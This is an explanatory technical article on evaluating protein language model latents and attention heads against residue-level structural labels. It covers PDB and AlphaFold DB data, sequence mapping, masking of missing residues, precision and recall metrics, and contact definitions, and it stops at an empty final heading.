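# Scoring the latents and attention heads of protein models against residue-level structure

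## Protein structures, protein models and how agreement is measured

Protein language models are neural networks trained on amino-acid sequences. They are not trained on folded structures, but some of their internal signals correspond to features of the folded protein. A single unit may be active mostly on residues in helices, or one component may link residues that are far apart in the sequence but touch in the fold. To test such a match, researchers compute labels from the protein's structure, extract the signals using methods from interpretability research (the study of what neural networks compute internally), and score how well the two agree.

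### Residues, atoms and folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which 20 types are common. Each link in the chain is called a *residue*. All residues share the same core atoms: a nitrogen (N), a central carbon written Cα, and a second carbon (C) that carries an oxygen (O). These atoms, joined end to end, form the *backbone*. The *side chain* branches off at Cα and differs between amino acids, making a residue large or small, charged or neutral, water-loving or oily. The side chain's first carbon is Cβ. Glycine has no Cβ because its side chain is a single hydrogen atom, so any label that depends on Cβ positions needs a special rule for glycine.

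Structural biologists measure distances in ångströms (Å), where 1 Å is a ten-billionth of a metre. Structure files give each atom's x, y and z coordinates in this unit, so the distance between two atoms is

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² + (z₁ − z₂)²).

*Dealing with Coordinates*, a guide from RCSB PDB, the American partner in the Protein Data Bank, includes a sample record with the Cα of one lysine at (11.119, −12.888, 8.550) and its Cβ at (11.255, −11.538, 7.841). These atoms are 1.53 Å apart, the length of an ordinary carbon–carbon bond. The Cα atoms of neighbouring residues are about 3.8 Å apart, so the common 8 Å cutoff for calling two residues "in contact" is only about twice this distance.

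The order of the residues is the protein's *primary structure*. *Secondary structure* is the local shape of the backbone, most commonly an alpha helix or a beta strand. In an alpha helix, the chain coils like a spring, and each residue forms a hydrogen bond (a weak attraction, here between a hydrogen and an oxygen) with a residue further down the chain. A beta strand is an extended stretch of the chain that forms hydrogen bonds with neighbouring strands to make a sheet. *Tertiary structure* is the three-dimensional shape of the whole chain, including how its helices and strands pack together. Several folded chains may assemble into a larger complex. Some proteins have regions that never fold, or that fold only when they bind a partner; RCSB PDB's *Hierarchical Structure of Proteins* places these "intrinsically disordered" proteins outside the scheme.

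### What a structure entry contains

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the public archive of structures determined by experiment. It holds more than 250,000 of them, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive* (Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues, 2026). The core of an entry is a list of atoms, one per line. Each line gives the atom's name, residue type, residue number and chain, followed by its three coordinates and two other numbers.

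One of these is the *temperature factor*, or B-factor, which records how spread out the atom appeared in the experiment. Values under 10 indicate an atom that barely moves. Above 50 or so, the atom moves so much that the experiment hardly shows it. The other is the *occupancy*, the fraction of molecules in the crystal that have the atom in that position. It is usually 1, but a side chain may take up two positions. In entry 1a6m, a structure of the oxygen-storing protein myoglobin, the depositors modelled glutamine 8 twice, with occupancies of 0.57 and 0.43. The two versions of its Cβ lie less than 0.2 Å apart, but two atoms further along the side chain the gap is 2.7 Å. Which version a script picks would hardly affect a label computed from Cβ, but it might affect one computed from the tip of the side chain.

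Entries also have gaps. RCSB PDB's *PDB Overview* warns that structures may be missing loops or cover only one domain (a compact, separately folding part of a protein), and that most crystal structures lack hydrogen atoms. File format can cause problems too. The archive will stop issuing four-character entry codes in July 2027, and Feng and colleagues note that entries with only the new 12-character codes will not be available in the old PDB file format.

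AlphaFold DB holds predicted structures. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, takes a protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences and outputs coordinates for the atoms. By September 2026, Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offered over 260 million predictions, about a thousand for every experimental structure in the PDB. Most proteins that a language model can take as input therefore have a predicted structure but no experimental one. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) describes what an entry shows: the predicted model coloured by confidence, the domains found by automatic methods, and a plot of the predicted error between parts of the structure. The alignments behind the predictions are also available.

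The confidence score is *pLDDT*, the predicted local distance difference test. LDDT compares a predicted structure with an experimental one without superimposing them. It takes the distances between all pairs of atoms that lie within a set radius of each other in the experimental structure, and computes the fraction that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is the average of the four fractions. If 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of the distances pass, the score is about 84 out of 100. LDDT can't be computed without an experimental structure, so AlphaFold estimates it. According to *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, AlphaFold's developers trained a separate output of the network to predict, for each residue, the LDDT that the predicted structure would get against the crystal structure.

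EMBL-EBI's *pLDDT*, a training page from the European Bioinformatics Institute, gives the usual interpretation of the score. Above 90, both the backbone and side chains are typically accurate. Above 70, the backbone is usually right and some side chains are misplaced. Below 50, the region may have no fixed structure, or it may have one that AlphaFold lacked the information to predict. High pLDDT throughout a protein does not show that its domains are positioned correctly relative to each other. To assess their positions, AlphaFold DB provides the *predicted aligned error*, which has a value for every pair of residues.

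AlphaFold model files store pLDDT in the temperature-factor column, and UCSF ChimeraX reads it from there, as described in *ChimeraX AlphaFold pLDDT Coloring*. A high value in that column means an atom's position is uncertain in an experimental crystal structure but confident in an AlphaFold model. A script that filters both kinds of file by the same rule will therefore keep the wrong residues in one of them.

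### Inside a protein language model

ESM-2, a family of *masked* language models from Meta, is the usual test subject. During training, the developers hid about 15% of the residues in each sequence, and the network learned to predict them from the remaining residues on both sides. Much interpretability work, including *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026), uses the smallest version, which has 8 million parameters and six layers. Each layer represents each residue as a vector of 320 numbers.

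Each layer calculates an update to each residue's vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum, which passes through the whole network, is called the *residual stream*. Each residue has its own stream, and information moves between residues only through attention.

An *attention head* is the component that moves it. From each residue's vector the head computes a query q and a key k, two shorter vectors of length d, and it sets the weight from residue i to residue j to

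α(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d).

The weight determines how much of residue j's information enters the update for residue i. For a protein of length L, the head produces an L by L matrix of weights. All weights are positive, and each row sums to 1, counting the start and end markers that the model adds to the sequence. The matrix need not be symmetric, since j may have a large weight in the update for i while i has almost none in the update for j. ProtBert, one of the models examined in *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020), has 30 layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 480 matrices for every protein.

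The residual stream is harder to read, because a single one of its 320 numbers usually responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network, with a single hidden layer, that researchers train afterwards to pull these apart. It takes the vector x of one residue at one layer, expands it into a long list of values f(x), and rebuilds the original from that list:

f(x) = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df(x) + c.

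Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises non-zero values so that only a few entries of f(x) are active on any one residue. Each entry is a *latent*, which adds a fixed direction, its column of D, to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, expanded the 320 numbers of the small ESM-2 into 10,240 latents per layer and found that far more latents than original units matched known biological annotations. The training objective includes no biological annotations, so whether a given latent corresponds to anything a biologist would recognise has to be tested.

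### Values per residue and values per pair

For a protein of 200 residues, a latent gives 200 numbers, one per residue, and an attention head gives 40,000, one per ordered pair of residues. Structural labels also describe either single residues or pairs, as do AlphaFold's confidence values.

| | One value per residue | One value per pair of residues |
|---|---|---|
| Signal in the model | latent | attention head |
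| Structural label | secondary structure, solvent exposure, pocket membership | contact |
| AlphaFold's confidence | pLDDT | predicted aligned error |

Signals and labels in the same column can be compared directly. Comparing a signal with a label in the other column takes an extra step, and the choice of step affects the result. To score heads against binding sites, which are a property of single residues, Vig and colleagues counted a pair (i, j) as positive whenever j, the residue receiving the attention, belonged to a site. The score then measures how much attention goes to binding sites, regardless of where it comes from. A latent with one value per residue can't be matched to pair labels directly, but one can test whether the residues on which it is active lie close together in space. Structure predictors such as ESMFold, which builds on ESM-2, also keep a vector for every pair of residues,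 and an autoencoder trained on those vectors has latents with one value per pair.

### Why sequences carry information about structure

A model trained on strings of letters can contain information about three-dimensional shape, and the likely explanation is evolutionary. Suppose that residues 30 and 95 touch in the folded protein, one positively charged and the other negative, and that their attraction helps hold the fold together. A mutation that flips the charge at 30 weakens the protein, and the organism's descendants fare better if a second mutation flips the charge at 95. Over millions of years, related proteins in different species come to have opposite charges at these two positions in most cases, though which one is positive varies. Biologists inferred contacts from such *coevolution* with explicit statistical models well before protein language models existed.

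A masked language model can use the same correlation. If residue 30 is hidden, the identity of residue 95 helps predict it. Vig and colleagues found heads whose weights concentrate on contacts. They suggest this may be because attention to a hidden residue's contacts provides useful context for predicting it. For binding sites, they suggest a different mechanism. A site that must bind a particular molecule changes little even as the rest of the sequence evolves, so it helps identify the kind of protein.

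Coevolution explains how a protein language model could pick up structural information without learning physics. Simon and Zou cite evidence that these models mostly store coevolutionary patterns and have not learned the forces that make a chain fold. An attention head that tracks contacts is consistent with the model having learned either coevolutionary patterns or folding physics.

### Measuring agreement

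Suppose an evaluation set has 10,000 residues, and 100 of them (the positives) line a binding pocket. The *base rate* is 1%, which is also the expected precision of random guessing. Low base rates are normal in this field. In the data of Vig and colleagues, 1.3% of residue pairs were contacts and 4.8% of residues belonged to binding sites.

Two invented latents, A and B, are each either on or off. Latent A is active on 1,080 residues, including 90 of the 100 in the pocket. Latent B is active on 50 residues, including 40 in the pocket. *Precision* is the share of active residues that are positive, and *recall* is the share of positives on which the latent is active. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

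| | Latent A | Latent B | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.083 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.40 | depends on threshold |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.53 | at most about 0.02 |
| PR-AUC | 0.08 | 0.33 | about 0.01 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Real latents have graded activations, so precision and recall depend on the threshold for calling a residue active. The last two metrics don't require choosing a threshold. *PR-AUC* is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold falls. For latent B, the first 40% of recall comes at a precision of 0.80. The remaining 60% comes only when the threshold drops to zero and every residue counts as active, at a precision of 0.01. The area is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.33. This stepwise sum is known as average precision. Some software instead joins the points with a straight line, which would give latent B about 0.56.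 The difference is especially large for sparse latents, because they are exactly zero on most residues and so leave a long gap in the curve.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half. In random pairs of one pocket and one non-pocket residue, latent A is active on the pocket residue and silent on the other 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Another 18% of pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

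By AUROC, latent A is clearly the better pocket detector, yet eleven of every twelve residues it picks out are wrong. Its false-positive rate is only 10%, but there are 9,900 negatives, so it produces 990 false positives alongside 90 true positives. AUROC does not depend on the number of negatives. With ten times as many non-pocket residues of the same kind, latent A would keep its AUROC of 0.90 while its precision fell below 1%. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 for every label, which makes it easier to compare a rare label with a common one. But precision and PR-AUC are the relevant metrics for judging whether an active latent means "pocket".

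PR-AUC and F1 scores have to be compared with their chance level, which depends on the label. Setlur and colleagues reversed the usual direction and used local backbone geometry to predict where each latent would be active. Each latent is active on roughly 1% of a protein's residues, so random scores give a PR-AUC of about 0.01, and the study's cutoff of 0.3 for stronger matches is about thirty times chance. In the same study, the random baseline had a median F1 of about 0.5 on labels that apply to whole proteins.

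## Choosing structures and matching them to the model's input

All of these metrics compare an array of activations with an array of labels, and they assume that the same position in both refers to the same residue. To build the label array from a structure file, an evaluator chooses an entry and a chain, matches each set of coordinates to a residue in the protein, marks the residues without coordinates, and aligns the result with the model's tokens (its units of input, one per residue plus a marker or two). Mistakes in these steps usually change the score without crashing the script.

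### Which entries to use

PDBj (2026), the archive's Japanese partner, counted 262,786 PDB entries on 11 November 2026. Nearly all come from three methods: X-ray crystallography, which infers structure from how a crystal scatters X-rays; electron microscopy, which combines images of many frozen copies of a molecule; and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures molecules in solution. Crystallography accounts for 81% of entries, electron microscopy for 13% and NMR for 6%, according to April figures from RCSB PDB (2026). But in the first quarter of 2026, electron microscopy supplied 54.5% of depositions and crystallography 44.5%, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026). A filter that keeps only crystal structures therefore discards more than half of the newest structures, which matter most to anyone who wants proteins that postdate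 a model's training data.

*Resolution*, in ångströms, is roughly the size of the finest detail visible in the data, so lower is better. At 2 Å most side chains are visible. At 3 Å the path of the backbone is usually clear, but the positions of many side chains are partly guesswork. Resolution cutoffs between 2 and 3 Å are common, and the right one depends on the label. Errors of a few tenths of an ångström matter less for a label that counts contacts within 8 Å than for one that marks side-chain atoms touching a drug molecule.

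NMR entries have no resolution, so a filter for "below 2.5 Å" drops them all, or keeps them all if the script reads a missing value as zero. They also usually contain a set of alternative models, often 20, and a script should read only one. For electron microscopy entries, a single resolution figure can be misleading because resolution can vary widely between parts of the same structure. The validation report attached to each entry can help judge quality, as it ranks the entry against the rest of the archive. PDBj's *Updated Validation Reports for Released PDB and EMDB Entries* (2026) describes new percentiles for the Q-score, which measures how well a microscopy map supports the positions of the atoms.

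The archive changes every week, so a published evaluation should list its entries or draw them from a dated snapshot. *2026 News* (2026), from wwPDB, which runs the archive, announces a snapshot of 1 January 2026 with 246,905 structures; yearly snapshots go back to 2005. In the new archive layout, the entry code 1abc becomes pdb_00001abc, so a script that joins two tables by entry code will find no matches if one table uses the old form and the other uses the new one.

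### Which chain, and with what around it

The coordinates in a crystal entry describe the *asymmetric unit*, the smallest piece that can be repeated by symmetry to build the whole crystal. It may hold one copy of the protein, several copies, or half of a working complex. The archive separately provides the *biological assembly*, the complex that the protein is thought to form in the cell.

A protein language model normally reads one chain at a time, so most evaluations compute labels from a single chain. Using the full assembly instead rarely changes secondary structure labels, but it matters more for solvent exposure, because a residue at the interface between two chains looks exposed when the partner chain is left out. It can also change the contact labels in a homodimer, a complex of two identical chains. For example, residues 40 and 110 may touch only when they are in different chains.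 Evolution can couple those positions just as it couples contacts within a chain, but an attention head that links them would be scored as wrong if the labels came from one chain alone.

Labels computed from a single chain can miss structure that depends on other chains. Labcompare's *1.7 Million Protein Complexes Added to AlphaFold Database* describes an extreme case, a slime mould protein that looked disordered as a single chain. When it was modelled as a homodimer, the two chains intertwined and each supplied half of a stable domain. It is therefore safer to compute labels with the whole assembly present and then keep the labels for one chain. If the asymmetric unit holds several copies of that chain, scoring all of them would count the same evidence several times, so it is reasonable to score only the copy with the fewest gaps.

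### Three sequences for one protein

A PDB chain involves three sequences, which differ for several reasons. The first is the natural protein's sequence in UniProt, the main public database of protein sequences. The second is the sequence of the sample used in the experiment, which structure files list under the heading SEQRES. The third contains only the residues that have coordinates.

| Difference | Example | Effect if ignored |
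|---|---|---|
| Unresolved loop | No coordinates for residues 125–132, which moved too much | Every later label shifts by eight positions |
| Expression tag | Six extra histidines that help to purify the protein | Labels shift, or land on residues that the natural protein lacks |
| Engineered mutation | Alanine in place of a lysine | Side-chain labels describe the wrong amino acid |
| Modified residue | Selenomethionine in place of methionine, a common aid in crystallography | Some parsers skip it as a non-protein molecule, which leaves a false gap |
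| Insertion code | Residues numbered 52, 52A, 52B and 53 | A script that keeps only the integer merges three residues into one |

Insertion codes exist because depositors choose their own residue numbers, often to match a well-known relative of the protein. If the new protein has two extra residues after position 52, depositors can number them 52A and 52B so that later residues keep the same numbers as in the relative. Residue numbers in a PDB file may also start at any value or skip values.

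SIFTS translates between these numberings. PDBe's *Structure integration with function, taxonomy and sequence*, from the archive's European partner, describes it as a residue-level mapping between UniProt and PDB entries, with updates every week. One of the summary files from PDBe gives the start and end of each matched segment in all three numberings. Take an invented sample of 210 residues, with a ten-residue tag followed by part of a longer natural protein:

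| Numbering | Segment start | Segment end |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sample (SEQRES) | 11 | 210 |
| Depositors' residue number | 1 | 200 |
| UniProt position | 41 | 240 |

The residue that the depositors numbered 50 is position 60 in the sample and position 90 in UniProt. The tag has no UniProt position, so it gets no label. The offset holds only within a segment, so if the experimenters had cut out a loop, the two resulting segments would have different offsets. A fixed offset also fails when the numbering includes insertion codes, and the residue-by-residue SIFTS files are the better source in that case.

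Aligning the sequences directly instead of using SIFTS can pair the wrong residues, according to *SIFTS API*, the manual of the sequence-analysis package MIToS. Suppose the full sequence is AKGSLDGSTV and the residues with coordinates spell AKGSTV. The missing stretch could be LDGS or GSLD. Both alignments have six matches and one gap of four, so a standard alignment program has no basis for choosing between them. The coordinates can distinguish them, because if the G is chemically bonded to the K, it is residue 3 and not residue 7.

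PDBe-SIFTS, an open-source version that users can run on their own sequences, includes a refinement step based on backbone connectivity. In *PDBe-SIFTS for protein sequence-structure mapping*, Bellaiche, Choudhary and colleagues at EMBL-EBI report that this step improves about 2% of chain alignments across the PDB. Before refinement, the software has to find the right UniProt entry, and its top choice matched the curated one in 93.1% of cases. They attribute most of the mismatches to ambiguous cases, such as nearly identical proteins from related species and chimeric constructs, in which one chain combines parts of different proteins. An evaluation can usually leave out chains that map to more than one UniProt entry.

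The evaluator also has to decide which sequence to give the model. The UniProt sequence is the natural choice but may include long stretches that the experiment never covered. The sample's sequence is easier to index but includes any tag. Giving the model only the residues with coordinates is the worst option, because it joins the two ends of every missing loop. The model then receives a sequence that no organism makes, in which residues that were 20 positions apart can become neighbours.

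### Missing residues are unknown, not negative

A residue without coordinates has an unknown structural label, but code often labels it negative by default. The label array starts as all zeros and the script writes a 1 only where it finds a positive, so residues in a loop missing from the structure keep their zeros.

Suppose a latent is active on 20 residues of an enzyme. Twelve line the binding pocket, three do not, and five belong to a flexible loop over the pocket and are missing from the crystal structure. If the script leaves the loop out of the calculation, precision is 12/15, or 0.80. If it counts the loop as negative, precision falls to 12/20, or 0.60, although nobody has shown that those five activations are wrong. The error is systematic because missing residues tend to be flexible and near the surface, so latents for flexible loops lose more precision than latents for the buried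 core.

The fix is a third array, a *mask*, which records whether each residue has a usable label. Residues without one are excluded from both the latent's score and the base rate. For contacts, a pair is usable only if both of its residues are. In a chain of 300 residues with 30 missing, the mask removes 10% of residues but 19% of pairs. The score still describes only the ordered parts of proteins, because masking does not make the remaining residues representative.

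### Tokens, limits and the off-by-one error

ESM-2 puts a marker before the first residue and another after the last, so a protein of L residues gives L + 2 vectors. Other models differ; ProtT5, for example, adds only an end marker. Meanwhile biologists count residues from 1, and Python counts array rows from 0. With ESM-2's start marker in place, residue 70 sits in row 70. If the script removes the marker, residue 70 moves to row 69, where an ordinary label array also has it. The error comes from keeping the marker on one side only:

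| Row | Model output, start marker kept | Label array |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | residue 69, activation 0 | residue 70, positive |
| 70 | residue 70, activation 8.2 | residue 71, negative |

In a hypothetical set of 100 proteins of 300 residues, each with one catalytic residue, a latent is active on that residue in 90 of the proteins and nowhere else. When its activations are correctly aligned with the labels, its precision is 1.00, its recall 0.90 and its F1 0.95. If the activations are shifted by one residue, they miss every catalytic residue, and all three scores fall to 0. AUROC drops from 0.95 to 0.50, and PR-AUC from 0.90 to the base rate of 0.003, about the same as for a latent unrelated to catalysis.

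The same bug is easy to miss when a team tests its code on broad labels such as helices. If a latent is active on all 12 residues of a helix, a shift of one still leaves 11 matches, and precision and recall fall only to 0.92. Two simple checks catch the bug. The first compares the amino-acid letter from the structure with the letter in the model's input at every mapped position, allowing for known mutations. The second takes a latent known to fire on a single residue and recomputes its score with the labels moved by −3 to +3 positions; the score should peak at zero.

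ESM-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which leaves room for 1,022 residues if the start and end markers count towards that limit. Some evaluations drop longer proteins. If the code truncates them instead, the residues before the cut stay aligned, but those after it have no activations and belong outside the mask.

A third option is to split a long protein into overlapping windows. In *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, Thorstenson (2026) measured how much this lowers the precision of a method that predicts contacts by averaging attention heads, using proteins short enough to run whole. Precision was the share of true contacts among the L/2 highest-scoring pairs at least 24 positions apart. With half-overlapping windows, it fell by 0.1 percentage points at a window length of 384 residues, 0.8 points at 256 and 5.7 points at 128. Two residues further apart than the window length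 never appear in the same window, and at 128 this applied to 18.9% of true contacts. Row numbering also restarts in each window, so if a window begins at residue s and the start marker is kept, residue p is in row p − s + 1.

### Redundancy

The PDB samples proteins very unevenly. PDBj notes that many structural biologists deposit several related entries from one project, such as mutants or the same protein with different ligands (bound molecules). The archive passed 200,000 entries in 2023, but *Unified access to up-to-date residue-level annotations* (Choudhary et al., 2023) counted just over 61,000 proteins with a SIFTS match that year. Researchers have also studied some protein families far more than others.

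Suppose a test set has 1,000 proteins, 600 from one enzyme family and 400 from 400 other families. A latent has a precision of 0.9 within the large family and 0.2 elsewhere. Its average precision is 0.62 over all the proteins, but 0.20 over one protein per family. The 0.62 mostly describes one family, and its error bars would also be too narrow because the 600 related proteins are not independent tests.

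The usual remedy is to cluster the sequences and keep one protein per cluster. Setlur and colleagues did this with MMseqs2, a fast sequence-search program, before sampling 50,000 proteins. Their thresholds were 30% identity, the share of aligned positions with the same amino acid, and 80% coverage, the share of each protein that the alignment spans. Both proteins had to meet the coverage threshold. A 100-residue domain shared by proteins of 120 and 900 residues covers 83% of the first but only 11% of the second, so the two stay in separate clusters.

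That rule stops a common domain from grouping unrelated proteins, but it also leaves copies of the domain in many clusters. Clustering individual domains is a stricter test for a latent specific to that domain. A 30% identity threshold does not remove every relative, since proteins with lower identity can share a fold. It is best to apply the resolution and gap filters before clustering. Otherwise, a poor structure can become its cluster's representative, and filtering it out later would remove the whole cluster. Clustering the test set does not address overlap with the model's pretraining data, which needs a separate check.

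### What the PDB and AlphaFold DB each offer

A standard AlphaFold DB entry covers the whole UniProt sequence, numbered from 1, with coordinates for every residue, so it needs neither SIFTS mapping nor a mask for missing loops. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes* list 241,070,489 structures for version 6, which follows UniProt release 2025_03. The database's home page, AlphaFold Database (2026), also lists datasets from other groups, including several of predicted viral structures.

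| | PDB | AlphaFold DB |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 262,786 entries (November 2026) | 241 million in version 6, plus other datasets |
| Proteins covered | Those that someone has solved, often several times | Most of UniProt |
| Completeness | Gaps, truncated constructs, tags | Every residue, including regions with no fixed structure |
| Numbering | Depositors' own; needs SIFTS | UniProt positions |
| Ligands and metals | Yes, where present in the experiment | None in standard entries |
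| Partner chains | Yes | Mostly single chains; some complexes since March 2026 |

Differences between database versions can still cause misalignment. Between versions 4 and 6, the amino-acid sequence changed for 276,539 proteins, and 39 million entries disappeared because UniProt had retired them. An old structure file may differ from today's UniProt sequence by a few residues or a whole segment. About 175 million entries in version 6 kept their version 4 coordinates, so a version 6 label does not necessarily mean a new prediction. AlphaSync, a separate database, publishes updated predictions for proteins whose sequences have changed since the last release. It leaves out chains shorter than 16 residues and sequences containing the ambiguous letters B, Z or X, which an evaluator would probably want to exclude anyway.

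Ligands are the strongest reason to use the PDB. Proteins that contain metals make up about 30% of the archive, according to PDBj, and an ordinary AlphaFold model of such a protein shows the binding site without the metal. An evaluator can copy a binding-site label from a PDB entry to the predicted model using UniProt positions, though any error in the mapping will carry over to the label. According to its page, the AlphaFold Database has used SIFTS since October 2026 to transfer annotations extracted from scientific papers from PDB structures in the same way.

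AlphaFold DB now includes partner chains for more proteins, having gained 1.7 million predicted complexes in March 2026. University of Leeds' *Millions of AI-Predicted Structures Added to AlphaFold Database* (2026) reports that the release prioritised proteins from 20 heavily studied organisms. For most other proteins, only the PDB can show which surfaces a partner covers, and only if someone has solved the complex.

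AlphaFold DB's main advantage is its size. A latent that fires in one protein out of 5,000 may have only a handful of examples among non-redundant PDB chains but thousands in AlphaFold DB. Predicted structures are therefore useful for a first pass over thousands of latents, but they introduce a risk of circularity, because the labels derived from them and the language model may both reflect the same evolutionary patterns.

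## Labelling which residues are in contact

The structural label that matches an attention head's matrix of weights is the *contact map*, another L by L matrix:

C(i, j) = 1 if d(i, j) ≤ t and |i − j| ≥ s, and 0 otherwise.

Here d(i, j) is the distance between a chosen atom in residue i and the matching atom in residue j, and t is the distance cutoff. The *sequence separation* |i − j| is the number of positions between the residues along the chain, and s is its minimum. Published studies choose the atom, t and s differently, which changes which pairs are positive and how many there are.

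### Which atom to measure from

Cα is the simplest atom to measure distances between, because every residue has one. Cβ is more common because its position also reflects where the side chain points. Glycine has no Cβ, so its Cα is used instead. If two residues have Cα atoms 9.5 Å apart and side chains that point straight at each other, each Cβ lies about 1.5 Å closer to the other residue, so the Cβ atoms are about 6.5 Å apart. With an 8 Å cutoff, the pair is a contact by Cβ but not by Cα. If the Cα atoms are 6.5 Å apart and the side chains point directly away from each other, the Cβ atoms are about 9.5 Å apart, and the pair is a contact by Cα but not by Cβ.

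Another option is to use the shortest distance between a heavy (non-hydrogen) atom of one residue and a heavy atom of the other. Anishchenko, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2017) used this rule with a 5 Å cutoff in *Origins of coevolution between residues distant in protein 3D structures*. They chose 5 Å because the distances between strongly coevolving residues peaked near 2.8 Å, typical of hydrogen bonds, and 3.7 Å, typical of hydrophobic side chains packed together. This rule comes closest to measuring physical contact, but it depends most on side-chain positions, which are often uncertain at poor resolution.

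Hockenberry and Wilke (2019), in *Evolutionary couplings detect side-chain interactions*, measured how much the choice of reference point matters in 150 proteins. They adjusted the cutoffs so that each rule gave the same number of contacts per protein. Distances between Cα atoms and distances between side-chain centres had a median correlation of 0.97, mainly because most pairs are far apart by either measure, but the two sets of contacts overlapped by a median of only 63%. Cβ contacts overlapped with side-chain-centre contacts by 78%.

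Hockenberry and Wilke then scored one fixed set of predictions, the L/2 most strongly coevolving pairs in each protein, against each set of labels. Precision was a median of 43% higher (in relative terms) with side-chain centres than with Cα, and 13% higher than with Cβ. They argue that this is because coevolution mostly links residues whose side chains face each other, while a Cα rule also counts many pairs whose side chains point away. If attention heads mostly track coevolution, a Cα rule should lower their scores too. Hockenberry and Wilke recommend side-chain rules, but Cβ is the better default for comparing results with earlier work.

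### The distance cutoff

The usual 8 Å cutoff is a convention with no special physical meaning. It comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a recurring contest in which research groups predict structures that experimenters have not yet released. Yuan, Chen and Kihara (2012), in *Effective inter-residue contact definitions for accurate protein fold recognition*, compared 45 definitions and found that a 7.0 Å cutoff between Cβ atoms worked best for telling folds apart.

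A looser cutoff raises precision without any change in the predictions. In *Sequence co-evolution gives 3D contacts and structures of protein complexes*, 74% of high-scoring pairs between proteins were within 10 Å and 69% within 8 Å. False positives can also be close to true contacts in sequence position. In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) combined attention heads to predict contacts and found that false positives usually lay one to four steps from a true contact on the contact map. For example, a head might link residues 30 and 96 when the contact is between 30 and 95.

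### Why evaluations leave out nearby pairs

Residues close together in the chain are usually close in space too, whatever the fold. An ideal alpha helix shows how far this effect reaches. Each residue rises 1.5 Å along the helix axis and turns 100° around it, and the Cα atoms lie 2.3 Å from the axis. The distance between residues i and i + k is therefore

d(k) = √((2 × 2.3 × sin(50° × k))² + (1.5 × k)²).

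| Residue | i+1 | i+2 | i+3 | i+4 | i+5 | i+6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the axis (Å) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Along the axis (Å) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| Cα distance (Å) | 3.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 9.8 |

With an 8 Å cutoff and no minimum sequence separation, every residue in a long helix is in contact with the next four. Suppose a 200-residue protein has eight helices of 15 residues, and a head always attends to the residue four positions ahead. Of the 196 pairs four positions apart, 88 lie within a helix, so the head's precision is at least about 45%, even though its attention gives no information about the fold. A head that always attends to the next residue would score 100% on any protein.

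A minimum separation of 6 removes all these pairs if the cutoff is 8 Å, but not if it is 10 Å on Cα, because helix residues six positions apart are only 9.8 Å away from each other. The right minimum separation therefore depends on the cutoff.

Beta strands can also produce fairly local contacts. In a hairpin, the chain runs along one strand, turns, and comes back alongside it. If each strand has eight residues and the turn has two, the facing pairs are 3, 5, 7 and so on up to 17 positions apart. Most of these pairs meet a minimum separation of 6, but none meets a minimum of 24.

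### The CASP separation bands

The thresholds 6, 12 and 24 also come from CASP. In the 2004 round, Graña, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *CASP6 Assessment of Contact Prediction*, called contacts short-range at a separation of at least 6, medium-range at 12 and long-range at 24. These groups overlapped, so a contact between residues 30 positions apart belonged to all three. Izarzugaza, Graña and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of intramolecular contact predictions for CASP7*, added upper limits, which gave the bands in use today:

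| Band | Sequence separation |
|---|---|
| Short-range | 6 to 11 |
| Medium-range | 12 to 23 |
| Long-range | 24 or more |

The assessors concentrated on long-range contacts because these reveal the most about the overall fold. Recent work such as *Evolution-Aware MSA Reasoning for Subsampling via Factor Graphs* (2026) still uses the same filter. Published bands sometimes differ by one position. For example, *Evaluation of residue-residue contact prediction methods* defines long-range as more than 24 positions apart, which leaves pairs exactly 24 apart in no band. In a 200-residue protein, these are 176 of the 15,576 pairs at least 24 apart, or about 1%.

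Moving the threshold from 24 to 12 has larger effects, and in CASP7 it changed which method came first. Two entries from one laboratory performed best at a separation of at least 24, but BETApro beat them at 12 or more. Izarzugaza and colleagues suggest that the shorter threshold favoured contacts within beta sheets, which BETApro was built to predict. Attention heads can specialise in a similar way. Rao and colleagues found a head in ESM-1b, a forerunner of ESM-2, that correlated positively with contacts 3 to 5 positions apart and negatively with long-range ones, so its rank among heads would depend on the range of separations used for scoring.

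Thorstenson ranks only the long-range pairs, excluding those below the minimum separation. The formula that Vig and colleagues give counts those pairs as non-contacts, because it divides by all pairs with high attention. Suppose a head has high attention on 100 pairs, of which 60 are less than 6 positions apart in the sequence, and 30 of the other 40 are contacts. Its precision is 30/40, or 0.75, if the 60 nearer pairs are excluded, and 30/100, or 0.30, if they count as non-contacts.

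### How the rule changes the base rate

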